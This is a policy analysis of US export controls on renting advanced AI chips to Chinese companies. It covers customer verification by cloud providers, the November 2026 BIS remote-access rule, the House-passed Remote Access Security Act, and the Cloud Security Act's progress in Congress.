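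The first checks on remote users came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule that opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must show that the buyer has "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties, such as military users, from reaching the chips over a network. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to pass models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application.

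As a result, a cloud company in Shanghai that wants H200s under this policy must screen its remote users and disclose the Chinese ones, while an American company that rents out H200s in Virginia has no equivalent duty. The Shanghai company's checks may be unreliable, since BIS depends on the exporter to obtain the information and has limited means of verifying it inside China.

| Measure | Who would check or report | Status in December 2026 |
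|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2021 | Commerce to propose checks by US providers | Apparently in force, but binds no provider by itself |
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | US providers and their foreign resellers | Not final |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | AI developers and cloud providers, about themselves | Apparently not final |
| Licensing rule, January 2026 | Exporters and Chinese buyers of H200-class chips | In force |
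| Gottheimer's draft, January 2026 | US providers | Replaced by the June text |

No federal rule therefore requires American providers in general to verify the identities of foreign customers who rent chips in the United States. Providers must still avoid dealing with people under Treasury sanctions, so they have a reason to check names against the sanctions lists. They also remain subject to the limits on helping weapons programs and military intelligence. The November 2026 rule adds due diligence requirements for companies that export or transfer certain chips.

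### What a provider can see

Companies that commented on Commerce's plans in 2021 said there was no uniform practice for opening accounts, although providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method. That may be all a provider knows about someone who rents one server with a credit card.

A cloud provider will know far more about a customer who wants thousands of chips than about one who wants only a few. Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, and that customers have to reserve scarce chips in advance. The provider will want to be sure such a customer can pay, so it has commercial reasons to look into the company anyway.

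A provider can also use billing records to calculate how much computing work a customer could have done, without opening the customer's files. For example, 1,000 H100s running at a typical training speed could do as much work in a little over three months as DeepSeek needed for V3.

Egan and Heim based their proposal on this kind of record. A provider would add up each customer's computing operations and start thorough checks before the total reached a threshold. They suggested setting the threshold at the level used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to act. The provider would check the customer's company registration, directors, owners and stated purpose. It would report customers that showed warning signs on a government list, such as unexplained funding or large flows of data to a country of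 concern.

The threshold would have kept costs down because very few companies were training models of that size in 2023. It would also have missed V3, which took much less computing power than GPT-4. Egan and Heim expected more efficient training to create this problem and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. A threshold based on how many advanced chips a customer rents at once might work better for tracking Chinese companies' access to chips, since it would not depend on guessing how much computing power a worrying model requires.

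Providers can also look for clues in how a customer uses the chips. Training a large model usually keeps many closely connected chips busy for weeks, while the load on a public chatbot rises and falls with its users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concluded that providers could probably distinguish the two, and measure the computing power each customer uses, from information they already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious, reporting that software can recognize training accurately when customers cooperate but has not been systematically tested against customers who disguise their work. It also reports that the software is less accurate when customers spread training over several providers.

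A provider has much more trouble finding out what a model is for. Contracts generally bar it from viewing customers' data and code, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes viewing them technically impossible. A provider can ask a customer to state a purpose and compare the answer with the customer's known business. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such comparisons as low in effectiveness. A company that analyzes satellite images for farmers may look much the same from outside as one that analyzes them for a navy.

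### Shell companies and resellers

An identity check can correctly verify a customer without identifying the person the customer is acting for. The trading company in Singapore could pass with genuine registration papers and a genuine director, neither of which would reveal its client. Shell companies, which have few assets or operations of their own, exist partly to hide such clients.

Automated tools can help by searching corporate filings for links to restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate KYC checks that use these tools as moderately effective. However, the checks work best as a screen before a sale and cannot show what happens later. A provider that checks ownership when it signs a three-year contract may not notice when the customer changes owners in the second year.

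In 2023, Egan and Heim expected a new official American register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, to make it easier to identify who is behind shell companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register. A foreign company that rents chips through an American subsidiary therefore need not appear in it.

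A provider that sells through a reseller may never deal with the real customer. Its account is with the reseller, which divides up the computing power and sells it on, as seems to have happened when Shenzhen University rented Amazon's chips through Yunda. The 2024 proposal would have treated American resellers as providers. It would also have required providers to make foreign resellers run identification programs, and to drop within 30 days any that didn't. Gottheimer's January draft doesn't mention resellers, although regulations under it might have covered them.

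The 2024 proposal also had a gap, because it excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries. If Oracle rented chips to ByteDance in Malaysia through a local subsidiary, for example, that subsidiary would not have been a "U.S. IaaS provider", so the duty to verify would not have applied to it directly. Several companies had asked for the exclusion, arguing that the 2021 order did not cover foreign subsidiaries. The exclusion would have weakened the rule in the region where journalists have found most of the known rentals.

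Customers can also divide their work among providers, each of which sees only part of it. Banks face the same problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several smaller ones instead. Egan and Heim suggested that cloud providers share information with one another, which might raise antitrust concerns because the providers compete. The Stored Communications Act would not stop them from sharing customer records.

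### Would the checks catch anyone?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought the 2024 proposal would inconvenience honest customers without catching dishonest ones. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* argues that the people the government most wants to find are the most likely to use stolen identities, shell companies or accounts that someone else has already verified. Providers would have to examine documents from around the world in many languages, and they would have to check Americans too, because otherwise a foreigner could claim to be American. Like the Global Network Initiative, ITIF expected hackers to target the information that providers collected.

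ITIF also rejected the comparison with banks, because a bank sees the transactions it reports, whereas a cloud provider generally cannot see what its customers are doing. Cloud providers also lacked the legal protection that banks have when reporting suspicions. ITIF warned that foreign customers would move to non-American providers to keep the US government from being told about their work. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, joined other associations in asking Commerce to reconsider.

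Much of this criticism is convincing for the hackers the proposal targeted. Somebody who needs a few cheap servers for a week can open an account with a stolen card and then abandon it. The criticism is less convincing for AI training, because a company that wants 1,000 advanced chips for several months has to pay a large bill, deal with sales staff and move a lot of data, and it can't easily start again under a new name every week. Avellar and Grunewald argue that even a check that can be evaded can be worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive.

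The risk of losing customers is harder to dismiss. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the 2024 identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but advised BIS to delay the provisions on monitoring AI models until allies had adopted similar rules. This distinction makes sense because a customer with nothing to hide may be willing to show its registration papers but object to reports about its research.

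### A duty to check or a permission to report

BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it counted 25 providers. For the high one, it added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud services.

BIS expected each check to take 20 minutes and cost about $39 in staff time. Even its high estimate assumed only 1,000 new accounts per company each year, which may be far too few for the largest providers. At $39 a check, a provider with a million foreign customers would spend $39 million to check them all once. That would be a poor use of money if most of those customers were only hosting websites. Checking only customers who rent large numbers of advanced chips would make the total cost negligible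 for this industry, even if each check took a lawyer several days.

Banks' experience suggests how large a broad system can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The government's 2024 budget included $229 million and 350 staff for the Treasury office that runs the system.

False alarms are another drawback, and their number depends heavily on which customers the rule covers. In an invented example, a provider has 10,000 foreign customers, 20 of them fronts for Chinese AI companies. If its checks flag 80% of the fronts and wrongly flag 2% of everyone else, it sends the government 16 useful reports and about 200 mistaken ones. Searches for something rare usually produce more false alarms than correct results. If the provider checks only the 200 customers who rent the most chips,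 and all 20 fronts are among them, the same checks produce 16 useful reports and about four mistaken ones.

Fear of penalties can make over-reporting worse by encouraging companies to report anything doubtful. BIS has little spare capacity to sort through these reports. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of resources.

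A voluntary system like the one in the Cloud Security Act should produce fewer pointless reports, since providers face no penalty for not reporting. But it may also produce very few useful ones. A provider that reports a customer may lose the account to a competitor that doesn't report. A provider that looks closely at its customers also risks learning something that means it needs a license to continue serving them. Deliberately avoiding such knowledge is no defense, but it is difficult to prove.

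Some providers would report anyway, perhaps to protect their reputations or their government contracts. But if a provider sent no reports, BIS could not tell whether it had no suspicious customers or had never checked.

American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did little to enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Since few banks met a legal requirement until it was enforced, it seems optimistic to expect many cloud providers to report voluntarily on their best customers.

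*Governing Through the Cloud* describes an intermediate option, in which providers collect information and keep it until the government makes a lawful request. They would report automatically only in cases such as very large training runs. Most of this would not conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because keeping a record does not disclose it. The weakness is that BIS would still need a suspect before it could request the information.

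Letting providers report suspicious customers would fill that gap, and it would be more useful if providers had to know who their large customers were. ITIF opposed the identity checks but wanted Congress and the administration to remove legal barriers to sharing information. Congress could require identity checks on customers who rent more than a set number of advanced chips and add the June bill's exceptions for reporting suspicious customers.

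Combining Gottheimer's two texts as written would not achieve this. The January draft has no chip threshold, and it would send verifications to the intelligence agencies and CISA. The June exceptions protect only disclosures to the Commerce Department, so a provider that followed the January draft would still have no exception under the June bill unless Congress had its reports go to Commerce first.

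## Restricting remote access itself: the House-passed bill and the November 2026 rule

Under the Cloud Security Act, a provider could keep renting chips to ByteDance after checking its documents and reporting its account to the Commerce Department. Two other measures deal with the renting itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled products. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 already restricts remote access to chips in data centers outside the United States.

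### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the House-passed bill, H.R. 2683, in 2025. He told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, ABC News reported.

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Lawler's bill would add remote access to that list. It essentially defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service, to access a controlled item from a different location. The item can be anywhere. A company in Shanghai that rents 1,000 chips in Virginia has remote access to them even though the chips have never left the United States, so BIS could require the provider to get a license before serving the company.

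The bill would give BIS this power but would not require BIS to use it, so an administration could still let Chinese companies rent. Within the definition, the Commerce Secretary would decide which products and customers to regulate, how much computing power a customer could rent before the rules applied, and whether providers needed a license or only had to file a report.

That flexibility is useful for a technology that changes quickly. BIS could revise a remote access rule whenever a new chip made it obsolete, whereas the Cloud Security Act fixes its chip thresholds for 24 months. But the flexibility also leaves companies uncertain about what BIS will regulate, because an "item" can be software or technology as well as a chip. The House-passed bill would allow BIS to regulate some of the online software use that its 2014 opinion left unregulated. BIS could reassure software businesses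 by limiting its first rule to AI chips, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

The penalties would be those that already apply to illegal exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act, someone who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The maximum is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a contract the size of Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan, the civil penalty could reach $2.4 billion if BIS treated the whole contract as one transaction. Penalties that large would give providers a much stronger reason to investigate their customers than the Cloud Security Act does.

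The definition doesn't cover people who use the chips on site. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with hard drives full of data would have had remote access if they worked from a hotel, but not if they worked inside the data center. BIS might still be able to treat such a visit as a change in the chips' end use, the approach it took in November.

### How the November rule covers renting

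Only the House has passed Lawler's bill, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has no general power over remote access. The bureau has restricted much of the renting anyway by regulating the purpose for which companies ship chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba.

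The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order required agencies to change the wording. The chips it covers are mostly familiar. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips under 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" entries, except high-bandwidth memory, along with associated software and technology.

Suppose a cloud company in Japan orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Shipping the chips to Japan is an export or reexport, which now requires a license if the seller knows about the plan. Before November, the seller mainly had to ask who was buying the chips, but now it also has to ask who will use them.

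The rule also applies if the Japanese company had no such plan when it bought the chips. BIS treats the decision to start serving the Chinese customer as a change in the chips' end use, and therefore as an in-country transfer. The operator then needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that putting the chips into a foreign-made machine doesn't avoid this requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a little American content doesn't apply.

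This approach leaves much of BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing intact. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows that opinion considerably but does not entirely overturn it. Providing computing power is still not an export in itself, but it can be the reason a chip shipment needs a license.

The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, and BIS wrote that it covers data centers "wherever located". *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) described this correctly, but some press reports did not. Johnson wrote that the new restrictions applied to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. Such a rule would have changed little, since shipping advanced chips to a data center in China already required a license.

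### How much computing power is "significant"

The license requirement applies when a data center provides more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 758 H100s. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the limit is roughly 300 B200s, or a little over four of the 72-chip systems that ByteDance planned to use with Aolani. All three Asian deals with reported chip counts are well above the limit.

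TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer keeps them. In a little over four months at a typical training speed, 758 H100s could do as much computation as DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model, and in a year they could do almost three times as much. A Chinese company could therefore train a useful model while staying within the limit, although it would need about a decade to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, BIS's former threshold for an advanced model.

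A cloud company can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among its buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. This could describe most of a large cloud company's sites. The law firm advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest, and suggests that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and on how computing power is added up.

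A customer could still divide its work among unrelated cloud companies and stay below the limit at each. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much easier for answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of the model. The threshold is therefore better suited to preventing training, though BIS wants to prevent both uses.

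It is less clear how the limit applies when one data center has many small Chinese customers. BIS refers in one passage to serving "companies" and in another to serving "an entity". If 20 unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s, no single customer comes close to the limit, but together they rent more than twice the limit. A cautious operator would apply the limit to the combined total.

The rule also seems to leave out Nvidia's H20, which the Cloud Security Act would cover through its bandwidth limits. If so, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H20s in Malaysia without anyone needing a license under the rule. This is a real weakness, because the H20 is well suited to running finished models, which the rule is also meant to restrict. BIS could fix it by counting memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

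### What sellers and data centers must find out

The rule depends on "knowledge", which the export regulations define broadly. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks on whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A seller has to ask the data center about its customers, and the data center has to ask those customers who owns them. The rule also covers indirect access, so renting through a trading company in Singapore does not make it lawful to supply computing power to a client in Shanghai.

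A foreign data center with many Chinese customers therefore has to do some of the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed for American providers in 2024. These checks will have the same weaknesses. If a trading company conceals its client well, the seller and the operator may both lack the knowledge that triggers the license requirement, and BIS would have to discover the arrangement itself.

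Honest companies may do more than the rule requires. The threshold would let a neocloud rent 500 H100s to a Chinese customer, yet by late November sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Refusing is safer because a seller can't easily monitor how much capacity a neocloud rents to each customer after delivery.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

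Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a license. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". For an operator like Tencent's provider in Japan, this probably means BIS would refuse it new chips or put it on the Entity List.

This is an unusual way to enforce a license requirement, since operating without a required license would normally be illegal. BIS may have chosen the wording because an operator that keeps serving an old customer with chips it already owns has not exported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. Losing access to new chips would seriously threaten a neocloud that wants to grow, but it would matter much less to one content to run its existing chips for a few more years.

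Morrison Foerster also found that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Many operators bought their chips when BIS's published opinions excluded cloud computing from the regulations, and they could reasonably object if BIS now treated those purchases as suspect. BIS could point to its May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese parties, but the warning covered only weapons and military intelligence uses, and most of the known rentals were commercial.

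BIS will review license applications case by case and did not announce a presumption of denial, so the rule could stop most large rentals or allow many of them to continue, depending on who decides. BIS could also attach conditions to a license. For example, it might allow ByteDance's rental in Johor on condition that the operator report how ByteDance uses the chips, which would resemble the monitored access that GovAI recommended.

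The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops or choose videos on social media. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance owns TikTok, so the exception is valuable to both companies, which also develop leading AI models.

The distinction between recommender systems and chatbots may be hard to enforce, because both can run on the same chips and a provider often can't see which one a customer is running. ByteDance could rent 5,000 chips for TikTok's recommendations and use some of them for a chatbot at night. BIS could reduce the risk by requiring operators to keep recommender systems on separate machines, or by making customers certify their use and submit to occasional audits.

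### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Under another part of the rule, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of whom a data center there serves. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

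Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the exporter or other sender files reports (monthly, according to Stan). Oracle can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without the new country license, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Supporters can point out that US authorities have more control over Oracle, but the Malaysian company may see the exemption as help for American businesses.

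The exemption does not cover the separate requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies. If Oracle wants new chips in Malaysia to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP, the exporter still needs a license. The same requirement applies in Japan, although it is not one of the five countries.

BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences that could include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Washington needs these countries' cooperation to inspect data centers and interview witnesses, as it did from Singapore's police in the Megaspeed case. The threats may encourage that cooperation or make it politically harder to give.

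The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have required licenses worldwide, divided countries into tiers and limited the number of chips that many of them could buy. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, complained that it covered a vast range of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025).

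The November rule addresses part of that complaint. It has a size threshold and an exception for one common use, and BIS did not bring back worldwide quotas. But a Brazilian bank that wants advanced chips for its own business may now need a license even if it has no Chinese customers. Buyers in those five countries therefore face a burden similar to the one the industry objected to.

After the repeal, license requirements for advanced chips apply to the country groups they covered before January 2025, plus the five new countries. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept two parts of the old rule. One is a standing permission for certain exports connected with making advanced chips. The other extends controls on foreign-made chips produced with American technology to destinations worldwide. Without that extension, a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Japan might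 have escaped the new restrictions.

BIS also abolished 4E091, the classification for the parameters of advanced models. A court that used 4E091's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to interpret the Cloud Security Act would now be relying on a repealed rule.

The rest of the November rule concerns chip factories and packaging companies. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center products, and BIS has left designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. These changes deal with Chinese companies that have their own chips made abroad, so they have little to do with renting chips.

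### Chips inside the United States

The November rule does not appear to require a license for renting out chips in an American data center. It still applies only when there is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and such a rental involves none of them.

BIS's phrase "wherever located" describes the data centers to which a company exports or transfers chips, so it has no effect without an export or transfer, even though it might seem to cover data centers in Virginia. BIS also refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers when it explains the rule's purpose.

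Moolenaar's Select Committee on the CCP titled its statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), though in it Moolenaar more cautiously called the rule "an important step". The rule closes much of the gap abroad, where journalists found most of the known rentals, but the 1,000 chips in Virginia remain available to the company in Shanghai.

Counting linked data centers together could create an indirect exception. Suppose an American provider rents a Chinese company 700 H100s in Virginia and wants to ship another 100 to Malaysia for the same customer. If the two sites count as linked, the total exceeds the limit, and the shipment to Malaysia may need a license. The provider could still rent the customer all 800 in Virginia. It would help if BIS explained whether American sites count toward the total.

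This difference gives Chinese customers a reason to move to American data centers, as Tan predicted before BIS issued the rule. Lawler's bill would remove that reason if BIS used the new power in the United States as well as abroad. Until then, the Cloud Security Act addresses what the November rule leaves out, but only by permitting reports.

| Rental to a Chinese AI company | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act | Cloud Security Act |
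|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s from a US provider in Virginia | No license needed | BIS could require a license | Provider could report customer records only on a broad reading |
| 1,000 H100s from a US provider in Malaysia | License needed | BIS could require a license | Provider could probably name the customer in its application |
| 500 H100s from a US provider in Malaysia | No license for serving the customer, unless linked sites exceed the limit | BIS could require a license | As in Virginia |
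| 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider | License needed | BIS could require a license | Little effect |

### Reports that the bill would make lawful

Under the narrow reading of the Cloud Security Act, a provider may disclose customer data only when an export regulation makes disclosure necessary. In June 2026, few ordinary commercial rentals met that test. The November rule creates more situations that meet it.

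License applications are the clearest example. An American company that wants to keep serving ByteDance from a data center in Malaysia has to tell BIS who the customer is and how many chips the customer will use. The bill would let the company send that information to the Commerce Department as customer records. If BIS attached reporting conditions to the license, the bill would probably allow those reports too.

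In many of these cases, though, the provider would not need the bill. A customer that wants the license has good reason to consent to the disclosure, and consent is enough under existing law. The bill would be more useful when the provider suspects that a customer in Singapore is hiding a parent company in Shanghai, because that customer would be unlikely to agree to let the provider tell BIS.

Even then, the provider could comply by ending the rental without reporting anything, so on the narrow reading a court might say that a report was unnecessary. The same problem arises if the provider discovers that it has already served a hidden Chinese customer without a license. BIS encourages companies to disclose their own violations, but doing so is voluntary, so it may not count as necessary for compliance. Naming license applications and voluntary self-disclosures in the bill would remove the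 doubt.

The monthly reports on shipments to the five countries do not fit the bill's terms well. The sender must file them as a condition of shipping chips to American-owned companies. A chip seller is not necessarily a cloud provider, and an American-owned recipient is usually not a specified foreign entity. Unless BIS asks for details about the recipient's customers, the reports should seldom require the bill's exceptions.

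### Who counts as a Chinese customer

The November rule and the Cloud Security Act use different tests to identify the customers they are concerned with. The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The bill's definition of "specified foreign entity" depends on location, citizenship, majority ownership and several government lists.

| Customer | Restricted under the November rule? | Specified foreign entity under the bill? |
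|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company 60% owned by a Singapore company that is 60% Chinese-owned | Probably | Unclear |
| Startup based in Singapore, 51% owned by a Chinese citizen | No | Yes |
| Chinese doctoral student in Boston | No | Yes |
| Company based in Libya | Yes | No, unless it is on a list or has a qualifying owner |
| Singaporean-owned trading company acting for a Chinese AI company | Its client is | No, but its client is |

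The two tests nearly always give the same result for large Chinese companies. They can differ for a startup whose Chinese founder moves its headquarters to Singapore. The rule may no longer cover the startup, but the bill still would as long as the founder kept a majority stake and Chinese citizenship. Like BIS's 2023 requirement for chip sales, the rule handles the Malaysian company in the table better than the bill does.

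The two tests also cover different countries. More than 20 countries are under US arms embargoes, but the bill's ownership and location test covers only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An American operator in Brazil could need a license to serve a Libyan customer, yet no exception in the bill would allow it to name that customer to BIS. The practical effect is small because few Libyan companies rent as many as 758 H100s. Congress could prevent the problem by extending the bill's exceptions to any customer whose access requires an export license.

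### Doubts about legal authority

BIS has a strong legal argument for requiring a license to ship new chips to a data center that will serve Chinese AI companies. The statute plainly covers the shipment, and the requirement would extend BIS's long-standing practice of requiring licenses for exports with particular end uses, such as missiles and military intelligence.

The argument is weaker for chips that were already abroad. An operator might cite the 2009 opinion and say that it has always used its chips to provide cloud services, so a new customer does not change their end use. BIS would answer that computing for a local bank and training a model for a Chinese AI company are different uses of the same chip. Both positions are plausible, but an operator that continues an old contract has the better case, because its use has not changed.

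Opponents could also cite Lawler's bill, arguing that the House would not have voted to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. But courts generally give little weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier statute, and the bill would add something even if BIS already had that power, because it covers chips inside the United States. Enacting the bill would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis, because BIS would no longer need to describe a new rental as a transfer.

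A lawsuit would be hard to bring in any case. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on rulemaking and judicial review. As Johnson notes, BIS relied on the Act to issue the rule without first asking for comments. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but one that needs export licenses from BIS may be reluctant to sue.

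The rule is "interim final," meaning it took effect before the public could comment and BIS may revise it afterward. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licenses. If companies persuade BIS to change the threshold, it will have little time to do so before the license requirement begins for those services.

### Doubts about enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This probably doesn't affect the rule's validity, since BIS issued it under its own authority, but it is unclear how eagerly BIS will enforce a policy that others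 imposed on it.

The politics give some grounds for that doubt. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump left to meet Xi Jinping on the day BIS announced the rule. Case-by-case licensing would also let the administration loosen the policy later as part of a trade deal. But BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List a week after announcing the rule.

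*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, estimates how much enforcement could matter. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In its strict-enforcement scenario, the American total would be 12 times the Chinese total in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio would be between 5 and 17, depending mainly on how many chips China could make.

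That scenario also assumes that Washington stops chip smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China, so the November rule would account for only part of the effect. Still, the estimate suggests that the stakes are large. It also shows a limit to what any rule on renting can achieve, because by 2030 China's own factories could matter more than its access to American chips.

In Rhodium's other scenario, which is closer to the subject of the Cloud Security Act, the administration takes a more transactional approach and directs Chinese companies' remote access through the large American cloud providers. The American advantage falls from a peak of seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences in the White House keep the government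 from committing to either.

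## The bill's progress in Congress and who supports or opposes it

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing several new limits on AI chips as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Reporters did not name the Cloud Security Act among these measures. The House had sent it to the Judiciary Committee in June, and members never voted on the version Gottheimer tried to add to the defense bill.

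### The bill in the Judiciary Committee

A House committee can hold a hearing on a bill, amend it and send it to the full House, but most bills go no further because the committee doesn't act on them. The House and Senate must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

H.R. 9546 went to the Judiciary Committee because it would amend the Stored Communications Act, which is part of the federal criminal code. Most chip bills go to the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee, which oversee export controls and whose members have argued about Nvidia and China for years. Judiciary Committee members deal more often with search warrants and private messages, so they may see the bill mainly as a proposal to let companies give the government more of their customers' data.

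Moolenaar is a useful cosponsor because he is a Republican and his party controls the House. But the Select Committee on China, which he chairs, can only investigate and make recommendations, so it cannot send the bill to the House floor.

### The amendment to the defense bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach proposals to it that would struggle to pass alone. Gottheimer filed his amendment on 17 June, with Moolenaar as cosponsor. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026), a table of the amendments members filed, lists it as number 751. The table's one-sentence summary of the amendment describes new exceptions that would let providers disclose "the contents of communications and customer records to the Secretary of Commerce". The summary does not mention chips, China or export controls, so someone skimming the table could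 easily mistake the amendment for a surveillance measure.

The amendments are numbered past 1,300. The House Rules Committee decides which of them the House may consider, and the terms it set in July allowed members to offer only those printed in its report. The House had rejected an earlier set of terms by 198 to 224 on 30 June, the day Gottheimer introduced H.R. 9546. It accepted the July terms by 214 to 211 on 21 July.

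Number 751 does not appear to have made the cut. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor debate, lists five amendments under Gottheimer's name:

- a requirement that US officials urge allies not to enforce International Criminal Court warrants against one another's militaries
- a report on smuggling across the border between Gaza and Egypt
- survey questions about antisemitism in the military service academies
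- $5 million for science and technology education
- $5 million for a program that prepares service members for civilian jobs

The committee also allowed an amendment that Gottheimer and Moolenaar had filed together against Chinese monitoring equipment on the Defense Department's rail cars, bringing Gottheimer's total to six. *Gottheimer Champions Six Amendments and Other Key Priorities* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) lists all six among his wins in the defense bill, along with money for defending against drones, but includes nothing about cloud providers.

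The Rules Committee does not have to explain its choices. It allowed some amendments that had little to do with the armed forces, so the subject alone probably did not rule out Gottheimer's. Two of the larger ones reauthorized the Defense Production Act and updated the Coast Guard's powers. Their sponsors, French Hill and Sam Graves, chair the committees that oversee those subjects. Gottheimer had no Judiciary Committee leaders as cosponsors, which may have counted against him.

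The House passed the defense bill on 23 July (House Republican Conference, 2026). Gottheimer voted against it. He objected to election rules from the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act and to what he called anti-LGBTQ+ provisions, and he promised to fight to remove them from the final version.

### The chip measures in the December agreement

Other chip measures did much better in the Senate. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Two days later, Chow (2026) reported on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the bill in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

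The full Senate still had not passed its version of the defense authorization bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text the House had passed with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. Leaders of the two chambers would negotiate the final version.

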